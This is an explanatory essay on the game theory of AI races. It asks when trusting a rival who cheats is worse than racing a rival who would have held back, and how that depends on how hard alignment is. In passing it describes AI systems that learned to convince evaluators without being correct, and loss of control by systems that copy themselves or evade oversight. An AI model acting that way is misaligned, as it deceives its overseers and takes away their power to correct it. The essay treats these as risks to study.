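# How beliefs about alignment difficulty decide which mistake about a rival is worse in an AI race

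## Two ways to misjudge a rival, and why the difficulty of alignment matters

In an AI race, states or companies compete to be the first to build more capable artificial intelligence. A government in such a race has to choose between going as fast as it can and holding back, without knowing what its rival will do. It can err by trusting a rival that cheats, or by racing a rival that would have accepted limits. Which mistake does more damage depends partly on how hard it is to make powerful AI do what its builders want.

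### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Developers train a model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what it learns may differ from what they meant to teach. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. During training the coin was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

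Loss of control is an outcome in which powerful AI acts against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop it. A misaligned chatbot that its owner can switch off does not qualify. According to Bengio and colleagues, to cause loss of control a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction.

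Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reconstructs the usual case for building it first, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including some way around a rival's nuclear deterrent. The paper also explains why the discussion is nearly always about the United States and China. Only a rich state with access to AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could attempt this. The United States and its allies are best placed to do it, and China may be able to compete. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also treats China's ruling party as the rival, and describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial.

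Racing means giving up some safety to develop AI as fast as possible and be first. Katzke and Futerman cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress and in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the breadth of human ability). Restraint means slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI so that safety work can catch up. Its strict form is a moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a milder form, pacing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race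 when Amodei asked everybody to slow down.

### False trust and false suspicion

A reciprocator is a rival that holds back if the other side holds back and races if the other side races. A defector races no matter what the other side does.

False trust means holding back because one mistakes a defector for a reciprocator. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to slow down, and the American laboratories do so while the Chinese laboratories continue at full speed. Wagman (2026), an AI policy specialist at Harvard, warns in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the United States could then lose its advantage in what may become the most consequential technology of the century. He adds that the problem looks the same from Beijing, where officials may fear that American laboratories would continue in secret.

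False suspicion occurs when a country races because it mistakes a reciprocator for a defector. Suppose Beijing would have kept to a limit, but American officials are sure it would cheat, so they never offer one and urge their own companies to move faster. Beijing sees this and does the same, and both countries end up in a race that neither wanted.

This second mistake tends to be hard to notice. A reciprocator will race against a racer, so the American officials in the example can look at China's new data centres and conclude that they were right. A government that trusts a cheat at least has some chance of finding out, though perhaps too late.

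### Jervis and the rival's intentions

Scholars of international politics were arguing about these two mistakes long before the debate involved AI. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two accounts of conflict. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a 2017 set of teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes them in terms of carrots and sticks.

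The deterrence model describes what happens when one side wrongly trusts a rival. The first side makes a concession in the hope of better behaviour, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first side finally stands firm, the rival no longer believes it. The spiral model describes what happens when one side wrongly suspects a rival. The first side threatens or punishes the rival in the hope of better behaviour, but the rival takes fright or offence and becomes more aggressive. The first side then decides that it had been too mild and punishes harder.

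Britain in the 1930s is the standard example of false trust. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traces British policy partly to beliefs about how the First World War had begun, which disposed British leaders to think that Hitler wanted only to settle limited and legitimate grievances. They therefore treated an aggressor as an insecure defender. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, gives Benjamin Disraeli's government as an example of false suspicion. The historian Robert Seton-Watson judged that it greatly exaggerated Russia's ambitions, and that even the most confirmed Russophobe in the cabinet would have felt reassured after reading the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But Jervis notes that if governments could read each other's telegrams, they could also use telegrams to deceive, so nobody would believe them.

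A spiral can begin even between two states that want only safety, because much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less safe. This is the security dilemma in the title of Jervis's 1978 article. The article also gives a small example of how planners talk themselves into a race. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

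In Jervis's account, a government should be firm with an aggressor and reassure a frightened state, so disagreements over the two models are mostly about what a particular country wants. Jervis thought that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious and therefore mistake the other side's alarm for malice. Because a government can never be certain what a rival wants, the 1988 article recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if the government guesses wrong.

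That recommendation shifts attention from how likely each mistake is to how large a loss it would cause. (The loss is the value of the best choice, given what the rival really is, minus the value of the choice the government made.) Some Cold War hawks, people who wanted to outcompete the Soviet Union, reasoned this way. Jervis reports that Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, argued that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, it would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. The argument is valid if wasted money is the only loss from false suspicion. Jervis replied that the weapons would also frighten the other side.

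### What AI adds

Perle's argument has a further gap when applied to AI instead of weapons, because the race itself might end in loss of control. In the deterrence and spiral models, the danger comes from a rival who attacks out of ambition or fear. Loss of control could happen without an attack and without anyone wanting it. Katzke and Futerman contrast nuclear weapons, which need people to use them, with a superintelligence, which could act on its own. Loss of control would also hurt both sides. Wagman expects Washington and Beijing to keep disagreeing about surveillance, censorship and military use, but still thinks neither gains anything if systems that can copy themselves or evade oversight escape human control.

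Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes loss of control more likely because it draws resources away from research on control and into research on capabilities, and tempts states to take quicker and more dangerous routes. They also argue that superintelligence could be militarily decisive only if AI improved extremely fast around that level, which would leave very little time to work out new methods of control. This second argument is weaker as a case against racing than it may seem. If it is right, it applies to a lone developer too, so it is more a reason to fear militarily decisive superintelligence than to fear competition. The race itself does cause the diversion of resources. Katzke and Futerman leave open how likely loss of control is overall.

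The harder alignment is, the more likely a race is to end in loss of control, and so the worse false suspicion is compared with false trust. If the danger is great enough, racing is the wrong choice even against a rival that defects, provided that one racer is less dangerous than two.

Jervis made part of this argument in his 1978 article, using game theory. In the stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau, everyone likes joint cooperation best and abandons it only for fear that somebody else will. If a total breakdown becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the stag hunt turns into the game of chicken. A player of chicken who expects the other to stand firm does better to give way, because a breakdown is worse than being exploited. Jervis was thinking of war, and he also saw the drawback that a state that can credibly threaten a breakdown can extort concessions from one that cannot bear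 it. Wagman makes the common assumption that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is holding back too, which is true in the stag hunt but not in chicken. Whether an AI race resembles chicken depends in good part on how dangerous the technology is to the people building it.

So a judgement that seems to be about foreign intentions also depends on a technical question, how hard alignment is. Two American officials could read the same intelligence and agree that Beijing is as likely as not to honour a limit. Suppose one thinks engineers will solve alignment as they go along, and the other thinks a race would probably end with nobody in control. The first can reasonably want to race and the second to hold back. They could argue about China for years without discussing their actual disagreement, which is about alignment.

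### What "alignment is hard" can mean

People who say that alignment is hard may have quite different things in mind, and not all of them are reasons for restraint.

Alignment may be impossible. If so, no amount of research would make superintelligence safe. Racing would make no sense, since the winner would get a system that nobody can control. Slowing down would only postpone the disaster. The extra years would be worth having, but safety research could not catch up in that time, and the only real remedy would be never to build superintelligence. Amodei (2026) accepts this implication in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes that safe AI is possible and wants to slow down, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

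Alignment may be solvable but need years of research, and capabilities may advance faster. In that case, restraint gives researchers time to find the solution. In the September essay, Amodei argued that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment. The timing of a pause also matters. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study; he compares it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. A pause also has to last about as long as the work takes, because if alignment needs twenty years of work, a two-year slowdown leaves most of it undone.

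Alignment may instead be easy to get wrong in haste. In that case, the methods exist, or nearly do, but they work only for developers who train carefully, test thoroughly and hold a model back when they see signs of a problem. This is close to Amodei's position in the November essay, where he rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. That complaint is fair about the claim that care would be enough, but the claim that competition makes developers less careful has better support. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If haste is the problem, the slowdown need not be long,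 but it has to cover the steps that developers skip when they hurry.

Alignment could be both slow and fragile, and Amodei seems to think it is. The choice between racing and restraint depends on how much the risk falls when developers take their time. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent however slowly people build superintelligence has less reason to ask for a slowdown than someone who thinks it is 20 per cent in a race and 2 per cent without one.

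## The argument step by step, with numbers

As the danger of a race grows, false suspicion at some point becomes the worse mistake. A small model is enough to find that point and what it depends on.

### The premises

The model has one government and one rival, which is either a reciprocator or a defector. The government does not know which. A reciprocator notices what the government does and responds in kind, so the government never races alone against it. That leaves three situations: both sides hold back, both race, or only the rival races.

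A race between the two sides ends in loss of control with probability p, the race risk. The harder alignment is, the higher p is. Loss of control is equally bad for both sides, no matter whose system causes it.

The argument requires mutual restraint to be worth more than a gamble with a 50% chance of winning a race and a 50% chance of losing it. A government that expects to win easily may not accept this.

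Finally, the argument requires one racer to be less dangerous than two, for instance because a developer with nobody close behind has more time for testing. If only the rival races, the risk is kp, where k is the lone-racer ratio. If k is 0.5, a rival racing alone creates half the risk of a race between two.

### The weak conclusion and the strong one

People draw two conclusions from these premises and often run them together.

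The weak conclusion is that above some race risk, false suspicion is worse than false trust. This alone doesn't settle what a government should do. A government that is almost sure it faces a defector can accept the weak conclusion and still race, because its suspicion is unlikely to be false.

The strong conclusion is that above a higher threshold of race risk, racing is worse than holding back even if the rival races. The government then no longer needs to judge what its rival will do. If it holds back while the rival races, it will lose the contest, but a race between the two is so dangerous that losing is the better bet.

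The weak conclusion is enough to argue that Washington should offer Beijing a treaty and accept some chance of being cheated. Arguing that the United States should stop regardless of what China does requires the strong conclusion or some other reason.

Katzke and Futerman hold only the weak conclusion, although they call a race self-defeating in their paper's subtitle. They treat the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, so a government that knew it faced a defector would still have to race.

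In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deliberately keep the two conclusions separate. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the value of both racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they argue that no real rival is certain to.

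On their revised numbers, a state should race if its rival will, since racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. (They add in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would count against racing.) Racing never does worse than holding back on those numbers, because both are worth 3 against a restrained rival. Their case against racing therefore rests heavily on the claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If the rival either reciprocates or always races, racing always leads to a race between both and is worth 1. Holding back is worth 3 against a reciprocator and 0 against a rival that always races, so it is the better bet if the chance of facing a reciprocator exceeds one in three. They ask readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the role of the rival's response does not depend on them.

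*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is a closer published match for the strong conclusion. It calculates how bad loss of control must be, relative to the benefit of a safe win, before a state should pause. Above the "Cooperation Threshold", a state pauses if its rival does. Above the "Unilateral Break Threshold", a state pauses even if its rival races. The paper holds the chance that a racing winner loses control at 15 per cent and varies how bad that would be, whereas the strong conclusion is stated here in terms of a varying chance.

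### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published model. A government values winning safely itself at 1, mutual restraint at 0.8, a safe win by its rival at 0.2 and loss of control at 0. If both sides race, each wins half the time. The lone-racer ratio is 0.5.

If both sides race and keep control, the government gets 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half, which averages 0.6. They keep control with probability 1 − p, so the race is worth

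0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.6p

If only the rival races, it wins. The government gets 0.2 unless the rival loses control, which happens with probability 0.5p:

0.2 × (1 − 0.5p) = 0.2 − 0.1p

The cost of false trust is the difference between these two values:

cost of false trust = (0.6 − 0.6p) − (0.2 − 0.1p) = 0.4 − 0.5p

False suspicion leaves the government with a race between both sides when it could have had mutual restraint:

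cost of false suspicion = 0.8 − (0.6 − 0.6p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

With no risk (p = 0), the loss from false trust is 0.4 and the loss from false suspicion is 0.2, so false trust is the worse mistake, as hawks usually worry. As p rises, the loss from false trust shrinks and the loss from false suspicion grows. The two are equal when 0.4 − 0.5p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.2/1.1, or about 18%, and the weak conclusion begins to hold at that point. The loss from false trust reaches zero when 0.5p = 0.4, at p = 80%, and the strong conclusion holds from there.

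| Race risk (p) | Value if both race | Value if only the rival races | Cost of false trust | Cost of false suspicion | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.570 | 0.195 | 0.375 | 0.230 | 62% |
| 18% | 0.492 | 0.182 | 0.310 | 0.308 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 23% |
| 80% | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.680 | 0% |

(Required trust, in the last column, is the lowest probability of facing a reciprocator at which holding back is the better bet.)

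Nearly all of the change comes from the value of both sides racing, which drops from 0.57 to 0.12. Being left behind when only the other side races already had a low value, so the added danger reduces it only slightly.

At p = 80%, racing and holding back against a defector are worth the same to the government. If it races, it has an 80% chance of losing control and only a one in ten chance of winning safely. If it holds back, the chance of loss of control is 40%, and otherwise the rival rules. At p = 90%, holding back is worth 0.11 and racing 0.06, so the formula for false trust turns negative. Trusting a defector would still be a misjudgement of the rival, but it would do no harm because it would lead the government to the better choice.

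The thresholds of 18 and 80 per cent are far apart, so someone who puts the race risk at 30 per cent has good reason to accept the weak conclusion but, on these numbers, no reason to accept the strong one. The upper threshold depends heavily on k, and it would not exist if a lone racer were as dangerous as two. Both thresholds also depend on the values of the outcomes, above all on how bad a rival's victory would be.

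The example is biased towards restraint in one respect. It keeps the value of mutual restraint at 0.8 however high p goes, as if slow development stayed equally safe when alignment got harder. If restraint instead carried a quarter of the race risk, its value would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.25p), and the two mistakes would be equally bad when p is about 22 per cent rather than 18. The upper threshold would stay the same, because mutual restraint is impossible if the rival defects.

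The assumption that a reciprocator notices and responds matters more. Suppose the government could race in secret, at the same reduced risk as any lone racer, while the reciprocator went on holding back. It would win unless it lost control, so racing would be worth 1 − 0.5p. That is more than the 0.8 from mutual restraint whenever p is below 40%. So when p is between 18% and 40%, a government could think false suspicion is the worse mistake and still be tempted to cheat a partner that trusted it. The Cooperation Threshold of Roussel and colleagues marks the point where this temptation ends, so it is not the same as the weak conclusion.

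In the language of game theory, if neither side could see what the other was doing, the example would be a prisoner's dilemma below 40 per cent and a stag hunt from 40 to 80. Above 80 per cent, each side would do better to hold back whatever the other did. (It would not be a game of chicken, because even a lone racer would be in too much danger to profit from the other's restraint.)

### Required trust

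A government also has to consider how likely each mistake is. Let t be the probability that the rival is a reciprocator. Holding back is a mistake only against a defector, so its expected cost is (1 − t) times the cost of false trust. Racing is a mistake only against a reciprocator, so its expected cost is t times the cost of false suspicion. Holding back is the better bet when its expected cost is the smaller of the two, which happens when t is above

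required trust = cost of false trust ÷ (cost of false trust + cost of false suspicion)

In the example, required trust is (0.4 − 0.5p)/(0.6 + 0.1p). At p = 5% it is 0.375/0.605, or 62%. At p = 50% it is 0.15/0.65, or 23%. The weak conclusion holds when required trust is below 50%, and the strong conclusion holds when it is zero.

The idea is older than the debate about superintelligence. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky credit the political scientist Andrew Kydd with formalising it in work from 1997 and 2005. Their 2024 paper, *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, presents a version in which states are either "normal" or "bad". A bad state always acts hawkishly, while a normal one prefers peace as long as the other side is peaceful. If either side thinks the other is likely enough to be bad, both act hawkishly, even if both are normal.

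In the basic game, the two states move at the same time, so a normal state that is frightened enough will race just as a bad one does. A government that wants to know whether its rival will return its restraint therefore has to ask whether the rival is well disposed and whether the rival trusts it. For both to hold back, each must have the required level of trust in the other.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied the same reasoning to AI companies tempted to skimp on safety. A company should cooperate if doing so has a higher expected value than defecting, given the probability that the other company cooperates. The level of trust this requires, which the paper calls a "minimum trust threshold", depends mainly on the payoffs. One factor the paper lists as making cooperation more attractive is "shared downside", meaning that mutual defection is worth little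 to either side. In the worked example, race risk affects the choice almost entirely through shared downside.

Katzke and Futerman apply this idea to treaties. They observe that a state should defect only if the probability that its rival is cooperating falls below a critical level, and that this level drops as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. A treaty can therefore be worth keeping even if inspectors miss some violations. Katzke and Futerman give no figure for the critical level, but their illustrative payoffs imply one. Mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a race between both 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is better than one in nine, or about 11 per cent. In the worked example, required trust falls that low only when the race risk reaches about 65 per cent.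 Their threshold is low mostly because they assume that mutual restraint is ten times as good as a race, so someone who doubts that a race is so dangerous will want much better inspectors.

### The same rival, opposite policies

The two American officials from earlier agree about Beijing but not about alignment. Suppose both see a 40 per cent chance that Beijing would match American restraint. The alignment optimist puts the race risk at 5 per cent, and the pessimist puts it at 50 per cent.

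The optimist and the pessimist both reason correctly but reach different choices. The optimist needs 62 per cent trust to hold back and has only 40, so racing is the better bet, worth 0.57 against 0.44 for holding back. The pessimist needs only 23 per cent, so holding back is the better bet, worth 0.41 against 0.30 for racing.

News about China alone would change the optimist's policy only if it raised the chance that China is a reciprocator from 40 per cent to above 62. Evidence about alignment could also change the policy by raising the race risk from 5 per cent to above 30, the level at which someone with 40 per cent trust should switch. Which of these is easier depends on the evidence available, but a debate that considers only China misses the second possibility.

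Intelligence about the rival still matters. If both officials thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the rival was a reciprocator, both should hold back, and if they thought the chance was 10 per cent, both should race. Their disagreement about alignment decides the policy only when their shared estimate lies between 23 and 62 per cent. That wide range probably includes the estimates of many people who say they are unsure about China.

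An official may also be unsure about alignment. Since the value of each outcome changes in a straight line with p, such a person can simply use the average. Somebody who gives equal weight to 5 and 50 per cent should act as if the race risk were 27.5 per cent, and needs about 42 per cent trust. Uncertainty about alignment is therefore no excuse for planning on the low figure. (This assumes that the danger and the rival's type are unrelated, which may be false if a rival that also fears losing control is readier to hold back.)

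### Earlier statements of the argument

Holden Karnofsky described the core of the disagreement, without numbers, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He contrasted two ways of thinking about transformative AI. People in the "competition" frame care most about which country or company develops it first, while people in the "caution" frame care most that nobody develops it in a reckless hurry. He listed the difficulty of alignment first among the open questions that would help people choose between the frames. Those who expect alignment to be very hard tend to favour caution, and those who expect it to be easy are often more interested in competition.

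To show how little agreement there was, Karnofsky cited an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5 per cent, and others put it above 95 per cent. The survey did not cover races, but if estimates of race risk varied as widely, the required trust would range from more than 60 per cent to none at all.

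Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition, partly because they find helping the good side win more exciting than avoiding a disaster nobody intends, but he put serious weight on both frames. He also noted that a cautious person might want haste now, so that one country could gain a long enough lead to slow down later. The worked example leaves this possibility out, since its racers never stop to use a lead for safety. Karnofsky's essay links beliefs about alignment to policies but gives no threshold for how likely a rival must be to reciprocate.

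A year later, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, challenged the assumption that AI development is an arms race. She compared three games. In her arms race, a side gives up one unit to build weapons, and a side with more weapons takes ten units from the other. Each side does better by building. In her "suicide race", everything is destroyed if anyone builds, so nobody has a reason to. In her "safety-or-suicide race", there is a 50 per cent chance of destruction if anyone builds, and if everyone survives, a side with more weapons takes ten units as before. Each side then does best by making the same choice as the other.

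Grace said that a low enough risk turns the mixed game back into an arms race and a high enough one turns it into a suicide race, but she did not calculate the thresholds. On her payoffs, building is the better choice against a restrained rival until the chance of destruction reaches 45 per cent, and against a rival that also builds until it reaches 90 per cent. The strong conclusion therefore appears in her game too, but for an odd reason. Two builders are no more dangerous than one, and a side that holds back against a builder loses its ten units either way, to destruction or to plunder. Building uses up one unit but gives that side a chance of keeping the ten, and above 90 per cent the chance is too small to justify it. Grace herself pointed out that she had made up the parameters and that human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as the cost of some research, so the 90 per cent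 figure has no significance outside the game.

Her spreadsheet model gives a better reason to hold back against a defector. In one case she set the chance that unaligned AI causes doom at only 7 per cent, with a further 7 per cent chance that it locks in a mediocre future. The opponent spends everything on capabilities and nothing on safety. A player who spends everything on safety gives up a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, but this was still the best strategy. Half of the benefit of the player's safety work reaches the opponent, and making the opponent much safer was worth more than the lost chance of winning.

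A risk of 7 per cent is far below the 80 per cent in the worked example, mainly because Grace assumed the opponent would use aligned AI almost as well as the player would. If a rival's safe win were worth 0.95 instead of 0.2 in the worked example, the strong conclusion would hold at a race risk of 5 per cent or more. Grace thought her models were probably not very good, and claimed only that it is far from obvious whether a player in such a race should speed up or slow down.

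In 2024 a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong compared racing with standing aside using a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each uncertain quantity and averages the results. Outcomes were scored from 0 for extinction to 1 for AI built by a multinational project under no time pressure. Aligned AI was worth 0.95 on average if the United States won a race, 0.8 if China won one, and 0.85 if China built it without a race. The average risk of catastrophe was 10 per cent, 20 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. The result favoured racing, which averaged 0.754, over standing aside, which averaged 0.722.

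The writer then asked what would happen if the United States tried to bring about the multinational project instead. Trying was worse than racing with a 10 per cent chance of success and better with a 20 per cent chance. The post gives 20 per cent as the threshold, but the same averages put the break-even point at about 13 per cent. The break-even point is a form of required trust, and it is low because a Chinese victory is only slightly worse than an American one in the simulation.

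In the simulation, China always builds the AI when the United States stands aside, so the headline comparison shows only that racing beats holding back against a defector. One reader objected that China might well slow down too, and the writer conceded the point. The simulation also rules out the strong conclusion. The United States wins a little over half of the simulated races, so the overall risk in a race is about 15 per cent, the same as when China builds alone, which gives a lone-racer ratio of 1. The writer justified this by saying that success at alignment depends mostly on whether the problem is easy, and not very much on effort. Another reader replied that this assumed the conclusion.

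The writer chose the original risk figures to suit a typical reader but was personally much more worried. In a reply to a comment, the writer roughly estimated the chance of doom at 60 per cent, mostly from races, and at 45 per cent without a race. With these estimates in the same calculation, racing is worth about 0.35 and standing aside about 0.47, even though China never holds back.

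## Does holding back make anyone safer if the rival races anyway?

The LessWrong writer's personal estimates favoured standing aside, and they put the danger from one side racing alone at three quarters of the danger from both racing. If the two dangers had been equal, racing would have come out slightly ahead, at about 0.35 against 0.34.

If the rival will race anyway, the government's choice should depend on how much danger it adds by racing too. The danger of the race as a whole is therefore not enough reason to leave it.

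### The lone-racer ratio in the worked example

For any lone-racer ratio k, the worked example gives

cost of false trust = 0.6 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × (1 − kp) = 0.4 − (0.6 − 0.2k)p

When k is 1, this comes to 0.4 × (1 − p), which is above zero unless disaster is certain. Racing is then never the worse choice against a defector, however hard alignment is, because the danger is the same either way and, if everybody survives, the government would rather have had a chance of winning.

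| Lone-racer ratio (k) | Weak conclusion starts at | Strong conclusion starts at | Required trust at p = 50% | Required trust at p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 80% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 19% | 89% | 26% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | never | 29% | 11% |

Changing the ratio barely affects the weak conclusion. Being left behind is worth at most 0.2 at any ratio, so the ratio makes little difference when race risk is low. The strong conclusion changes a great deal with the ratio and eventually no longer holds.

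Put more simply, holding back against a defector is the better choice if the chance of keeping control in a race is less than a third of what it would be if the rival raced alone. (The third comes from dividing the value of a safe rival victory, 0.2, by the average value of a race that ends safely, 0.6.) At p = 80% and k = 0.5, the chance of keeping control is 20 per cent in a race and 60 per cent if only the rival races, which is exactly a third. Someone can be very pessimistic about alignment and still doubt that one more racer reduces the chance of keeping control that much.

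*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using investment theory. A firm facing a large, irreversible loss usually does better to wait. But in a race to artificial general intelligence, a catastrophe would hit the side that waited as well as the side that moved. The loss is therefore the same whichever a competitor chooses, and making it larger does not deter anyone from moving.

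Even with a ratio of 1, though, the case for racing weakens as the race risk rises. At a race risk of 80 per cent, the government gains only 0.08 by racing against a defector and loses 0.68 by racing against a reciprocator, so an 11 per cent chance that the rival would reciprocate is enough to justify holding back. The ratio matters most to a government that is nearly certain its rival is a defector.

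### Why a lone racer might be safer

If one side stops racing, a rival that continues may race less recklessly, because competitors cut corners partly in response to pressure from others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find second place unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. Officials with no rival close behind them would have less reason to accept that risk.

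*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested for this behaviour in people. Its 338 participants played in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also gave a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

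The researchers did not find the effects they had set out to find. Players whose maximum risk was 90 per cent behaved no more safely than those whose maximum was 60, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict how safely they played. The opponent's last move did predict it, with the odds of an unsafe choice 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move as after a safe one. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment gives only modest support to the idea that a rival eases off when it is not pressed, because Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their main hypotheses had failed, and because the setback in their game hurt only the player who took the risk.

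A rival may also slow down because it has less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so it adds less as the follower catches up. In an illustrative calibration, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader, and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and derived the 81 per cent from them. The figures show how the mechanism works but don't measure it.

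### Two models of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this probability. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. In the worked example, a rival's safe win is worth 0.2, so e is 0.8.

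If there are two teams and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each settles on a safety level of µ/(2e), where e is enmity, or on total safety if that exceeds 1. With enmity at 0.8 and µ at 0.5, the level is 0.31 and the chance of disaster is 69 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 79 per cent, because two teams that know they are close both skimp on safety. In that version, the stronger team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, so a team that is well ahead can be more careful. A lead of 0.2 allows a level of 0.25, and a lead of 0.4 allows 0.5.

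A team without competitors would gain nothing by skimping on safety, so it would choose total safety. This makes the lone-racer ratio zero, but only because total safety always works in this model. If even the most careful team failed half the time, every team's chance of success would halve. The teams' incentives would stay the same, and the race risk would rise from 69 to 84 per cent. A lone racer would run a 50 per cent risk, for a ratio of 0.59. If the most careful team failed nine times in ten, the ratio would be 0.93.

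A small change in the model's assumptions can reverse the strong conclusion. Competition here reduces the chance of success to 31 per cent of a lone racer's, just under the third needed to make racing worthwhile, so either team would do slightly better to quit publicly than to race. (Quitting is not an option in the published model.) If µ were 0.6 instead of 0.5, so that skill counted for a little more and risk-taking for a little less, each team would do better to stay in.

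*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models a race that unfolds over time. Two states each have a level of technical knowledge from one to three, and in each period each has some chance of moving up a level. Each decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster, while a version one level below its knowledge is weaker and safer. A state at level three has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to both sides, where e is enmity and again runs from 0 to 1.

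Much of the danger depends on what the state that is behind does. It waits if its inferior technology is unlikely to work or if it doesn't greatly mind losing. If enmity is high and the technology might work, it deploys something it does not yet understand. Stafford and colleagues compare this state to a runner who is close enough to win, but only by cutting a corner. In such a race, the risk of disaster falls when the trailing state catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely.

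A state with no competitor would wait for level three, which is perfectly safe, so the ratio is zero here too, for much the same reason as in the older model. In the draft, a leader that slows down and lets the follower catch up makes the race safer if the follower is hostile and capable, but restarts the contest if the follower was so far behind that it had given up. Stafford and colleagues warn against managing the gap based on these results and think that reducing enmity may do more good. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk.

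### Why a lone racer might be just as dangerous

The states and teams in both models take risks only because they have competitors. A real defector may be careless for other reasons, and if so, holding back will not make it careful. Its leaders may not believe that humans could lose control of AI, or they may want results before a party congress or an election.

Two careless projects could still be more dangerous than one, since each might fail separately. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of losing control whatever the other does. If the failures are independent, the risk with both racing is 51 per cent and the ratio is 0.59. If both projects would fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a training method they share, the risk remains 30 per cent and the ratio is 1. Copying makes shared flaws more likely. Even if the failures are fully independent, the strong conclusion in the worked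 example holds only if each project has more than a two in three chance of failing, which means a race risk of at least 89 per cent.

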